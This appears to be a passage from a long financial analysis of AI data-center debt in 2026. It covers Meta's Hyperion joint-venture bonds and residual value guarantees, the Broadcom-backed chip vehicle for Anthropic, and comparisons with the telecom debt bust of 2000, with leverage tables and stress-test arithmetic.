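Oracle has also changed its contracts to reduce its own borrowing. It said in March that in most of the large AI contracts it signed in early 2026, customers either pay for the chips in advance or supply them. By June the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware came to $75 billion. This protects Oracle's lenders, since the customer bears more of the risk that chips lose value. But when the customer is OpenAI, the need to raise cash shifts from Oracle, which is rated BBB−, to a company that expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns.

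It is harder to judge whether the contracts are profitable enough. Oracle's management says margins on the new contracts match or exceed those on older ones, but the company does not report the cost of AI computing separately from its software business. For the two combined, direct costs rose 56% in fiscal 2026 while revenue rose 19%, and the profit margin fell from 63% to 59%. Some decline is normal while new data centers fill up. If the margin is still falling once most of the Abilene site is in use, S&P will have less reason to expect positive free cash flow in 2028.

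## Meta's Hyperion and debt held in separate vehicles

Oracle borrows mostly in its own name, so its bonds appear in its accounts. Meta had a special-purpose vehicle borrow $27.3 billion for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and it leaves that debt out of its own accounts. Meta will be the only tenant, and it has promised to cover the shortfall if it moves out and the buildings sell for too little. The lenders therefore depend on Meta almost as much as if they had lent to it directly.

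Hyperscalers had less need for such vehicles when they could pay for data centers from operating cash. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that would be more than their combined cash from operations.

### The sale to Blue Owl

Meta began building Hyperion in December 2024 as its sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds managed by Blue Owl, which also invested in the New Mexico site. At that price, Meta's remaining 20% was worth about $0.6 billion. Beignet, the joint venture between Meta and the funds, then sold bonds that pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049.

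| Source of money | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 27.3 | 90% |
| Blue Owl funds | 2.5 | 8% |
| Meta | 0.6 | 2% |
| Total | 30.4 | 100% |

A 10% fall in the project's value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta's own leverage at the end of 2025 was only 25% by book value and 4% by market value, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Yet S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

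The $30.4 billion probably does not include chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $2.6 billion for buildings and power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Hyperion's planned capacity is 2,064 megawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. At the same cost per megawatt, Hyperion's buildings and power would cost about $27 billion, and its computing equipment another $58 billion. Beignet's lenders therefore have a claim on the buildings, while Meta bears the risk that the chips lose value.

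### The right to leave every four years

Meta has signed five consecutive four-year leases on the Hyperion campus, running from 2029 to 2049. It can leave all or part of the campus when a lease ends in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. Leases on data centers of this size usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site. Meta expects to use each generation of chips for roughly four years, so it can decide whether it still needs the buildings before it installs new chips.

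Lenders would hardly have financed a 24-year bond on the strength of a four-year lease. Meta therefore added a *residual value guarantee*, like the one Nvidia offered in Ohio. If Meta leaves, the joint venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta owes

payment = the larger of 0 and (guaranteed minimum − sale price)

Meta said the guarantee is capped and covers the first 16 years of operation, which takes it to the last exit date in 2045. In the talk slides *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) explains that the minimums are high enough to pay off the bonds.

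The table below shows how this protects lenders if the campus sells for only $10 billion, a third of its cost. It assumes that Beignet repays the bonds in 20 equal yearly payments from 2029 and that the guaranteed minimum always equals the remaining debt.

| Meta leaves in | Debt left ($ billion) | Meta pays ($ billion) | Lenders' recovery if Meta pays (cents per dollar) | Lenders' recovery if Meta cannot pay (cents per dollar) |
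|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24.2 | 14.2 | 100 | 41 |
| 2037 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 100 | 49 |
| 2041 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 100 | 66 |
| 2045 | 8.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A low sale price hurts the lenders only if Meta cannot pay. If the campus were worthless in 2033, Meta would owe about $24 billion, roughly two months of its expected 2026 capital spending. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a fall in demand for AI computing would not necessarily stop it from paying.

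Meta bears most of the construction risk too. According to findvalue23 in *Study*, an investment blog that draws on S&P's rating report, Meta must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, though it gradually gets the money back as credits. It also covers any costs above 105% of the budget. At the New Mexico site, by contrast, a late opening could leave the developer owing interest without receiving rent.

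The bonds are still slightly riskier than Meta's own bonds. Meta owes rent and may owe a guarantee payment, but it is not liable for the bonds themselves. The guarantee is capped, and lenders could end up arguing with Meta about whether its conditions have been met.

### A coverage ratio of 1.12

Van Nieuwerburgh puts Beignet's debt service coverage ratio at 1.12, as Schmedders reports. On the repayment schedule assumed above, the yearly figures would be:

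| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash available for debt payments | 2.8 |
| Interest and principal | 2.5 |
| Left for the owners | 0.3 |

With a ratio of 1.12, the cash available could fall by about 11% (1 − 1/1.12) before it no longer covered the payments. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese report by 许 on a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, gives a ratio of about 1.15, which would allow a fall of about 13%.

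Both margins are thin. Two of CoreWeave's older loans have repayment schedules designed to keep expected cash at 1.4 times the remaining payments. But CoreWeave's income depends on delivering computing services, whereas Meta owes the same rent however much it uses Hyperion. During a lease, weaker demand for AI would not reduce Beignet's income. If Meta stopped paying, nearly all of that income would disappear, and even a ratio of 1.4 would not help much.

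The rating agency KBRA gave a Michigan data center's $14 billion of notes a BBB rating, four steps below Beignet's A+, although their average coverage was slightly higher, at 1.14. Repayment of the Michigan notes also does not depend on the tenant renewing its lease. The ratings come from different agencies, but the comparison suggests that Beignet's high rating is due to Meta's promises rather than Beignet's coverage.

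The thin margin matters more to the owners. The $0.3 billion left each year after debt payments would give them a return of almost 10% on their $3.1 billion, but an 11% fall in available cash would eliminate it.

### Why Meta's accounts leave out the debt

Meta leaves Beignet's bonds off its balance sheet because it owns only 20% of the joint venture and has concluded that accounting rules do not require it to include the venture's debts. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but listed the decision as a *critical audit matter*, a label for judgments an auditor found especially difficult. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a financial magazine, argued that Meta's treatment of the debt fits badly with the risk investors thought they were taking. They had bought the bonds largely because of Meta's promises.

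Meta also leaves two of those promises out of its accounts, because it judged that neither met the probability test that applies to it. A company has to count the rent it would owe after renewing a lease only if renewal is likely enough, which Van Nieuwerburgh takes to mean a probability of at least 70%. It has to record a guarantee like Meta's only if it will probably have to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the result a "probability vacuum", because Meta will either renew or face a claim under the guarantee, but it records neither.

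Suppose Meta has a 60% chance of renewing in 2033, and that if it leaves, the campus is equally likely to sell above or below the guaranteed minimum:

| Outcome | Probability | What Meta owes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | 60% | Four more years of rent |
| Meta leaves, and the campus sells below the minimum | 20% | The shortfall |
| Meta leaves, and the campus sells above the minimum | 20% | Nothing |

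Neither obligation is likely enough to count on its own, although Meta has an 80% chance of owing one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh says Meta is certain to owe one of them, which is slightly exaggerated because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold well.

If the rent is about $2.8 billion a year, all five leases would cost $56 billion. Meta has to count about $11 billion for the first lease, and it will add the later ones only when it renews them.

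Other hyperscalers also have large commitments outside their balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that they had about $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that was not on their balance sheets. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* reports that S&P put the leases these companies had signed but not yet begun at about $675 billion. Much of this is ordinary rent on unfinished buildings, which companies disclose in the notes to their accounts. Not all of it comes from vehicles like Beignet.

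A BIS article calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations resemble debt but mostly sit outside company balance sheets. Meta announced Hyperion's leases and the guarantee when it made the deal, but Beignet does not have to file annual financial reports with the SEC. Global Crossing's investors, by comparison, could find its capacity swaps in a note to its quarterly accounts.

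### What Meta gains

Beignet's bonds paid 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's own debt, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides. That adds about $5.7 billion of interest by 2049, which Meta pays through its rent. His paper gives a difference of at least 1 percentage point and more than $5 billion in added interest.

He argues that Meta gets much more than this in return. Investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a software company than at a company that owns expensive infrastructure. Keeping Hyperion off its balance sheet makes Meta look more like a software company and protects its credit rating. He notes that, as of March 2026, S&P included neither the later leases nor the guarantee in its calculation of Meta's debt. Investors then valued Meta at about $1,640 billion, so the arrangement would recoup the extra interest if it raised that value by 0.35%.

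Hyperion's debt alone probably does not have this effect. The $27.3 billion was less than 2% of Meta's market value, and any analyst could add it back. The argument is more convincing if Meta finances many data centers this way, because the total would be large enough to change how investors see the company.

Meta's right to leave is also worth less than it seems. If Meta had borrowed the money itself, it could still sell the campus in 2033. With $24.2 billion of debt left and a sale price of $10 billion, it would have to cover the same $14.2 billion shortfall. The guarantee removes most of the flexibility of the short leases, so Meta seems to be paying the extra interest mainly for how its accounts look.

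The price of the bonds rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar soon after the sale, which lowered the yield to 5.68%. Meta could therefore have borrowed at a lower rate if it had waited. Pimco had bought almost $18 billion of the bonds and made about $2 billion on them. BlackRock, another large investment firm, bought more than $3 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. In the summer of 2026, PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reported that investors priced the bonds more like US government debt than like AI debt.

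### S&P's warning about Meta

On October 30, 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, meaning it might lower the rating within two years. It kept the rating at AA−, six steps above Oracle's. S&P expected Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and its debt from about 0.1 times earnings in 2025 to more than 1 times in 2027, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). It also thought Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing capacity to other companies, while Meta mostly uses its own.

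Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026). The shortfall is small for a company of Meta's size, and debt of 1 times earnings is still very low.

S&P also changed its outlook to negative for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a vehicle that had raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas. Meta owns 20% of that project, and funds run by BlackRock own the rest. The two sites are in different states and have different owners, but both groups of lenders depend on Meta as the tenant, so an investor who held both bonds would have had little protection against trouble at Meta.

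Pimco had already sold about half of its Hyperion bonds by late October. Prices later fell as technology companies issued more debt, Schmedders reports.

### Anthropic's chips and Broadcom's guarantee

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing capacity. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt stays off Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if the sale brings in less than the remaining debt.

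| | Hyperion | Anthropic's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $35 billion |
| What the vehicle owns | Buildings and power equipment | Chips |
| Who pays the rent | Meta | Anthropic |
| Who covers a shortfall on resale | Meta | Broadcom |

On paper, the chip vehicle's lenders are better protected than Hyperion's in one respect, because two companies would have to fail before they lost money, while Hyperion's lenders would lose both the rent and the guarantee if Meta alone failed. Broadcom's promise let the vehicle borrow from senior lenders at an interest rate close to Broadcom's own. Holders of the junior notes, who are repaid after the senior lenders, rely on the value of the chips, which lose value much faster than buildings.

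The weakness is that Anthropic and Broadcom could get into trouble for the same reason. In this example, the vehicle still owes $20 billion when Anthropic stops paying:

| | Anthropic fails, but demand for AI computing stays strong | Demand for AI computing collapses |
|---|---|---|
| The chips sell for | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Broadcom owes | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Broadcom's sales of new AI chips | Little changed | Much lower |

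In the second case Broadcom owes three times as much just as its own income falls.

The risk of both companies failing can therefore be much higher than it looks. If Anthropic has a 10% chance of defaulting and Broadcom a 2% chance, and the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both default is 0.2%. But if a slump bad enough to bankrupt Anthropic raised Broadcom's risk to 20%, the chance that both default would be 2%. In his Chicago Booth article, Stefan Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that had guaranteed complex mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis and also had to pay the most when they were least able to.

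The comparison may be too harsh, because Broadcom also sells software and chips for other uses, so a slump in AI could weaken it without bankrupting it. Broadcom is also in a better position than Lucent was with Winstar. Lucent lent Winstar the purchase price and had to wait to be repaid, while the Anthropic vehicle pays for the chips with money from its lenders. Broadcom can keep the profit from the sale and may never have to pay anything under its guarantee. But because it has already given that guarantee, it cannot stop supporting a struggling customer as Lucent did.

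### Whether the right investors hold the risk

Van Nieuwerburgh's slides include an argument for these vehicles, that they place the risk with investors who can best withstand it. Pension funds, bond funds and private credit funds mostly invest money they have not borrowed, and some invest for wealthy individuals. The same feature helped protect American banks from the telecom defaults. Hepp adds that many lenders to AI infrastructure do not depend on short-term funding, so they can recognize losses gradually instead of having to sell at once.

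The argument fits some of the debt better than the rest. Hyperion's bondholders bear little of the risk that the data center loses value, because the guarantee leaves most of it with Meta. If AI demand disappoints, Meta's shareholders will pay, and they can probably afford to. The junior notes on Anthropic's chips do transfer the risk to their holders, whose ability to bear it depends on who they are and how much they have borrowed.

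Van Nieuwerburgh also gives the counterargument. Pension funds and insurers invest on behalf of ordinary households, which may not know they are exposed to AI. Banks are also partly exposed because, according to the BIS article, they provide credit lines to the vehicles. Banks could face losses or sudden demands for cash if a vehicle could not refinance or a lender called on a guarantee.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the debt banks hold. 许 reports an estimate of about $1.4 trillion of debt raised through such structures, roughly half of it held by banks. Hepp's estimates for project loans, asset-backed securities, private credit and loans secured by chips total only about $545 billion, which is less than the banks' share alone in 许's figure. The two estimates may cover different kinds of borrowers.

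## How far the telecom mechanism applies to AI debt

The telecom companies borrowed to build ahead of demand, their sales fell short, and lenders stopped refinancing them. Creditors then recovered little, because most potential buyers were short of money too. By early December 2026, AI companies had borrowed far more than the telecom companies had, and some lenders had pulled back. But finished data centers had paying customers, and no sizeable AI infrastructure borrower had publicly defaulted on or restructured its debt.

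| Link | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, late 2026 | AI compared with telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who borrows | Mostly young companies with weak credit | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and developers | Safer at hyperscalers, similar elsewhere |
| Earnings before interest | Often too low to cover interest | Cover interest at Oracle and CoreWeave; almost none at new developers | Safer, except at developers |
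| Repayment dates | Mostly 7 to 10 years after issue | Late for most hyperscaler bonds, early for neoclouds | Riskier at neoclouds |
| Asset life | Decades for fiber | About four to six years for chips, decades for buildings | Riskier |
| Unused capacity | Most fiber was dark (unused) | Computing capacity is scarce | Safer so far |
| Prices | Fell quickly | Fell until 2025, then recovered | Safer now, unknown later |
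| Supplier support | Loans | Guarantees, purchase promises and share purchases | Unknown |
| Customers | Many, often short of cash | Few, and mostly rich | Safer for one lease, riskier across a portfolio |
| Who holds the debt | Mainly bond investors, then banks | Bond investors, private credit funds and banks | Unknown |

### Debt compared with earnings

The largest difference is in earnings. The AI figures below are the latest quarter's figures multiplied by four, and CoreWeave's EBITDA is the earlier estimate based on its 2025 margin.

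| | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Interest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exodus, 2000 | over 50 | 0.25 |
| WorldCom, 2001, restated | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Oracle, August quarter of 2026 | 3.1 | 7 |

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are in a much stronger position. Morgan Stanley puts their combined leverage at 1.3 times, or 0.4 times after subtracting cash, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*.

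CoreWeave's ratios are almost the same as WorldCom's were in the year before WorldCom went bankrupt. However, CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in the year to September 2026, while WorldCom's EBITDA fell by a fifth in 2001. But CoreWeave has to earn back the cost of its chips within a few years, whereas WorldCom's cables could last for decades, so the same ratio of debt to EBITDA is more dangerous for CoreWeave once its growth stops.

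### The scale of the spending

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US investment in AI data centers will average about 2.8% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 0.8% for telecom from 1996 to 2003. He starts with plans for up to 200 gigawatts of new capacity, equivalent to 1,000 campuses of 200 megawatts each. At $8.2 billion per campus, they would cost $8.2 trillion, or about $1 trillion a year over eight years.

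A chart published by Parekh gives higher figures, 3.6% of GDP for AI and 1.1% for telecom, because it shows peak years instead of averages. The two sources must also define investment differently, because Parekh's peak for electrification, 0.5% of GDP, is lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's average for electrification, 1.1%. In both sources, the AI build-out is a little over three times as large as telecom's relative to GDP.

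That ratio depends on companies building what they have planned. In October, the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the US data center pipeline credible, according to Parekh. If companies built 35% of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 gigawatts, investment would average about 1% of GDP, not much more than in the telecom boom.

Forecasts of hyperscaler spending have risen quickly. At the start of 2026, analysts expected the five largest to make roughly $480 billion of capital investments that year. By May they expected nearly $690 billion, according to the bond manager PIMCO. A later Chicago Booth article puts 2026 spending at roughly double the $380 billion the five spent in 2025. For 2027, Morgan Stanley forecasts about $1.4 trillion for six companies, including SpaceX, while other analysts expect $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If the six had $900 billion of operating cash, Morgan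 Stanley's forecast would leave a gap of $500 billion, more than all AI companies borrowed in the first nine months of 2026.

As a group, the hyperscalers still depend less on outside money than telecom companies did. Their capital spending was only beginning to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, while WorldCom's was 2.8 times its operating cash flow in 2000. Oracle is the exception, because its capital spending in the August quarter was 2.4 times its operating cash flow, excluding customer prepayments.

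### What the debt consists of

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, divides outstanding AI debt into five types in his Chicago Booth article:

| Type of debt | $ billion | What mainly repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | 520 | The whole company's cash |
| Project and data center loans | 250 | Tenants' payments |
| Private credit | 200 | Varies by borrower |
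| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 | Mostly rent and lease payments |
| Loans secured by GPUs and other assets | 35 | Computing contracts, then the chips |
| Total | 1,065 | |

The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, because funds that lend privately disclose little. The list seems to leave out neoclouds' unsecured bonds. CoreWeave alone had about $21 billion of bonds and other debt outside its chip loans, vendor financing and bank credit line.

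Other totals are larger or smaller because they measure different things. Morgan Stanley counts new borrowing, which reached $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the $216 billion for all of 2025. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

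The $4 trillion includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of it will become ordinary spending on buildings and chips, so the total is not the amount lenders could lose. But the leases are growing fast. PIMCO found $822 billion of future lease commitments in the hyperscalers' spring accounts, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

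This borrowing has exceeded at least one major forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that in 2025 Morgan Stanley expected about $200 billion of corporate debt to help pay for hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 to 2028. The six largest companies borrowed about $254 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. This should reassure lenders to some extent, because more of the debt than expected is backed by a rich company instead of a single project.

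### The tightening of autumn 2026

Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in June 2026 and about $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. June was the peak of the year, so comparing September with it exaggerates the drop. Issuance averaged about $55 billion a month from January to August. September's total was less than half that, but still above the 2025 monthly average of $18 billion.

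Few borrowers got this money. SoftBank raised about $10 billion from high-yield bonds and Amazon raised £4.25 billion, together about two-thirds of the month's total. The data center operator Crusoe borrowed only about $500 million. AI companies sold no bonds in the US investment-grade market that month. Buyers there bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies but were wary of AI issuers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

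Morgan Stanley called September a pause, not a retreat, and expected borrowing to pick up in the fourth quarter. It gave three reasons for the slowdown:

- Companies had already borrowed heavily in the first half of the year.
- Permits, power shortages and local politics were holding up projects.
- Higher interest rates were forcing developers to renegotiate the terms of their loans.

The first reason is harmless, but the other two raise a developer's costs while it has no rent coming in. Investment banks earn fees from selling bonds, so Morgan Stanley had some incentive to make an optimistic forecast.

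By October the weaker borrowers were in more trouble. CoreWeave's bond yields passed 16%, and the SB Energy share sale was on hold. *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the high-yield market was shut. Nebius must repay or replace that loan within a year. It had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needed for its planned data centers. If Nebius and SB Energy borrowed everything they still needed, their borrowing would equal about 16 months of worldwide AI borrowing at September's pace.

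Elon Musk exaggerated when he wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from other businesses (quoted in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley 2026). In December CoreWeave obtained a $4.35 billion loan at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, although it needed a contract with Meta to get it. Musk was also contrasting neoclouds with SpaceX, which had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs.

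Construction also slowed. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that officials blocked, in 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Parekh summarizes. More than 1,000 US communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure. Nscale, a neocloud with a large Anthropic contract, had about 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips online in August.

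Stronger borrowers paid more but could still borrow. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros, but that the effects on similar companies' bonds had been small and temporary. In 2000, by contrast, fundraising by the weaker US telecom companies fell 96% between the first and second halves of the year. Neoclouds and new developers came closest to a similar drop in 2026.

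The tightening had not produced a large default by early December. Schmedders's December 3 article describes falling bond prices, lower credit outlooks and investors selling, but no default. In late October, Feeley, who expected many neoclouds to fail, also described restructurings as still to come. Lenders can renegotiate private loans without announcing it, so smaller restructurings may have gone unnoticed.

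### Lucent compared with Nvidia and Broadcom

Equipment suppliers again support their customers, but in a different way:

| | Lucent | Nvidia | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Winstar | CoreWeave; SB Energy | Anthropic |
| Main support | Loans to buy equipment | A promise to buy unsold capacity; an offer to guarantee resale value | A guarantee of the chips' resale value |
| Size | About $0.7 billion owed in late 2000 | $6.3 billion; up to $105 billion | Any shortfall on $35 billion of debt |
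| When the supplier pays | At the sale | If capacity goes unsold; if the assets lose too much value | If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little |
| Can it stop? | Yes, by refusing new loans | Not once it has signed | No |

Nvidia and Broadcom cannot withdraw a signed guarantee the way Lucent stopped lending to Winstar. But a guarantee lets a supplier report sales without lending anything, so the cost may not appear for years.

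The guarantee's value depends on the supplier's finances at the time, and Nvidia's income depends heavily on AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that data centers brought in $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the quarter to April 2026, or 92%. If those sales halved for a year, Nvidia would lose about $150 billion of revenue, and the same slump could reduce the value of the Ohio assets it has offered to guarantee.

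Nvidia could probably survive this, because $105 billion is only about four months of its sales, and the guarantee would cover a loss of value rather than the whole cost. But it could hardly rescue its other customers at the same time. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked in October how many neoclouds the market and Nvidia could support. Hepp considers supplier guarantees too opaque to measure reliably, so nobody outside Nvidia can answer that with confidence.

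PIMCO also points out that demand looks stronger than it is when suppliers help fund their customers' purchases. Lucent's loans caused the same problem. OpenAI's forecast gives some idea of how much AI demand depends on investors. It implies spending of about $1,038 billion from 2026 to 2030. If revenue grew by 77% a year, as forecast, customers would cover 73% of that spending and investors or lenders the rest. At 50% annual growth, customers would cover only 46%.

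### Hepp's stress test

Hepp mapped who owes what to whom across the five types of debt and then estimated the effects of a severe loss of confidence in AI. He assumed that AI-related shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. He calls this an illustration, not a forecast, and gives no probability for it.

Only a small part of that loss would reach lenders. A fall in Microsoft's share price would not stop it from paying rent, and strong companies would mainly face higher bond yields. Some weaker borrowers have loans that require more collateral when asset prices fall, and lenders that accept chips as collateral would revalue them and lend less against them. Project loans would be at risk if the tenant's credit weakened, the borrower broke a covenant, or the loan came due and no lender would refinance it.

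From this Hepp estimates credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion. The table shows how much debt would have to default to cause such losses, for different recovery rates:

| Recovery, cents per dollar | Defaults for a $60 billion loss | Defaults for a $140 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | $240 billion | $560 billion |
| 50 | $120 billion | $280 billion |
| 17, as for telecom bonds in 2002 | $72 billion | $169 billion |

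Excluding hyperscaler bonds, Hepp's total is $545 billion. If lenders recovered 50 cents on the dollar, about half of this debt would have to default for losses to reach his upper estimate. That would be a severe bust, but worse ones have happened. About 40% of European high-yield bonds defaulted in 2002 alone. If half of the $545 billion defaulted and lenders recovered as little as telecom bondholders did, they would lose about $226 billion.

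Telecom bondholders lost about $71 billion in 2001 and 2002. The US economy is now roughly three times as large in dollar terms, so a loss at Hepp's upper estimate would be smaller relative to the economy. But potential losses grow with the debt, and companies were adding tens of billions of dollars of debt a month.

Hepp expects the first losses to fall mainly outside banks, on private credit funds and specialized AI lending vehicles. Pension plans and endowments supply much of these funds' money. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money. Banks usually have senior claims on the same projects, so they would lose money only after junior investors had. He thinks the damage might appear slowly, through delayed projects, failed refinancings and lower valuations, rather than in one crisis.

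That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic. Banks hold roughly half of a $1.4 trillion total, according to another estimate, cited earlier in connection with Hyperion. Banks also lend to many private credit funds, so they could lose money indirectly.

### Warnings from central banks

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on November 18, similarly found that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but warned that they have strong links with funds and other nonbank investors. It also said that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge." According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the review drew parallels with the dot-com bubble and treated a wave of large share offerings as a possible sign of late-stage exuberance.

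In an earlier study, the ECB simulated a severe shock to global private credit markets and found only "limited" direct losses for euro area institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB added that this could change if private credit funds lent much more to AI companies. It also noted that these funds use less debt than the subprime mortgage lenders of 2006 and mostly have long-term funding, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara.

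The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It described how losses could spread even without a default. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy AI shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their lenders, which would raise interest rates for everyone. In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and some hedge funds reduced their borrowing. The limited effect on other markets is encouraging, but share prices partly recovered, so the episode was not a test of a longer fall.

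The Bank of England also suggested that AI investment may be pushing up global interest rates because it adds so much to the demand for funds. AI borrowers would then raise each other's borrowing costs. If interest rates were 2 percentage points higher, $1 trillion of new debt would cost an extra $20 billion a year. Hyperscalers could afford this, but a developer that expects only $1.12 of cash for every dollar of debt payments may not be able to.

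### Scarce capacity and rich tenants

The best argument that AI debt is safer than telecom debt is that the capacity being built is in use. In 2002, only 5% of the fiber that had been for sale a year earlier was in use. In 2026, Nvidia's newest chips were renting at record prices and Oracle could not meet demand. Revenue from AI users was also growing quickly, and Anthropic's rose twelvefold in a year.

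Physical limits on construction help prevent a glut of data centers. Fiber companies could multiply the capacity of an existing cable by adding equipment at each end, but a new data center needs land, permits and a large supply of power. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if supply problems stop some projects, existing data centers could become more valuable. A delay in New Mexico that hurts lenders there may therefore help lenders to a finished site in Texas.

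The main tenants of AI data centers can also pay. Exodus had about 4,500 customers, many of which were burning investors' cash, while Microsoft or Meta could keep paying rent on an empty building for years. In May, PIMCO judged the AI boom "more disciplined and far more financeable" than the telecom boom. Its later sales of AI debt suggest that it had become more worried about the price, even if its view of the tenants had not changed.

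The evidence of scarcity is good for 2026 but is little help in predicting 2029. Many contracts and nearly all the new bonds run beyond the period for which anyone can observe demand. In July, a Chinese laboratory released a free AI model that performed nearly as well as the leading US systems, and the ECB warned that cheaper models could undermine AI companies' expected earnings. Cheaper AI might increase total use enough to fill the data centers anyway, but Level 3 made the same argument about bandwidth, and traffic grew too slowly.

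Future supply may also require more revenue than AI can earn. The research firm Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return, according to Schmedders. Part of that shortfall would be missing profit, which hurts shareholders before lenders. The shortfall will be smaller if companies cancel many of the planned sites.

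### Aging chips, shared customers and new borrowing

Feeley argues that GPUs lose value faster than their owners repay the loans secured on them. He cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures show that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or roughly a third a year. The table assumes that $1,000 million of chips lose value at this rate and compares their value with two loans, each repaid in five equal yearly installments.

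| $ million | Value of the chips | Debt left on a $700 million loan | Debt left on a $900 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 656 | 560 | 720 |
| After 2 years | 430 | 420 | 540 |
| After 3 years | 282 | 280 | 360 |
| After 4 years | 185 | 140 | 180 |

Feeley is right about the larger loan, which exceeds the value of the chips for three years. The smaller loan stays just within their value. The estimate may understate the lenders' risk, because an old chip has fewer years of rent ahead of it, so its resale price should fall faster than its rent. But rents for older chips recovered in 2026, and a lender needs to sell the chips only if the customer stops paying. Fast repayment also gives lenders a protection that telecom bondholders lacked. Exodus and Level 3 repaid almost no principal in the early years of their bonds, so their lenders were still owed nearly everything when prices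 collapsed.

Rich customers reduce the risk of each lease but make many of the leases fail or succeed together. When S&P lowered its outlook on Meta, it did the same for two data center vehicles in different states. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that hyperscalers own many data centers themselves, so in a slump they could move work out of rented buildings and into their own. A tenant like Meta could hurt a landlord without defaulting, by declining to renew its lease.

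Share prices suggest that investors have noticed. Van Nieuwerburgh measured how much the shares of listed data center landlords move with the US stock market. In earlier years, these shares fell about 5% when the market fell 10%, but recently they have fallen about 10%. A pension fund that bought data centers as a safe alternative to technology shares would now get much less protection when the market falls.

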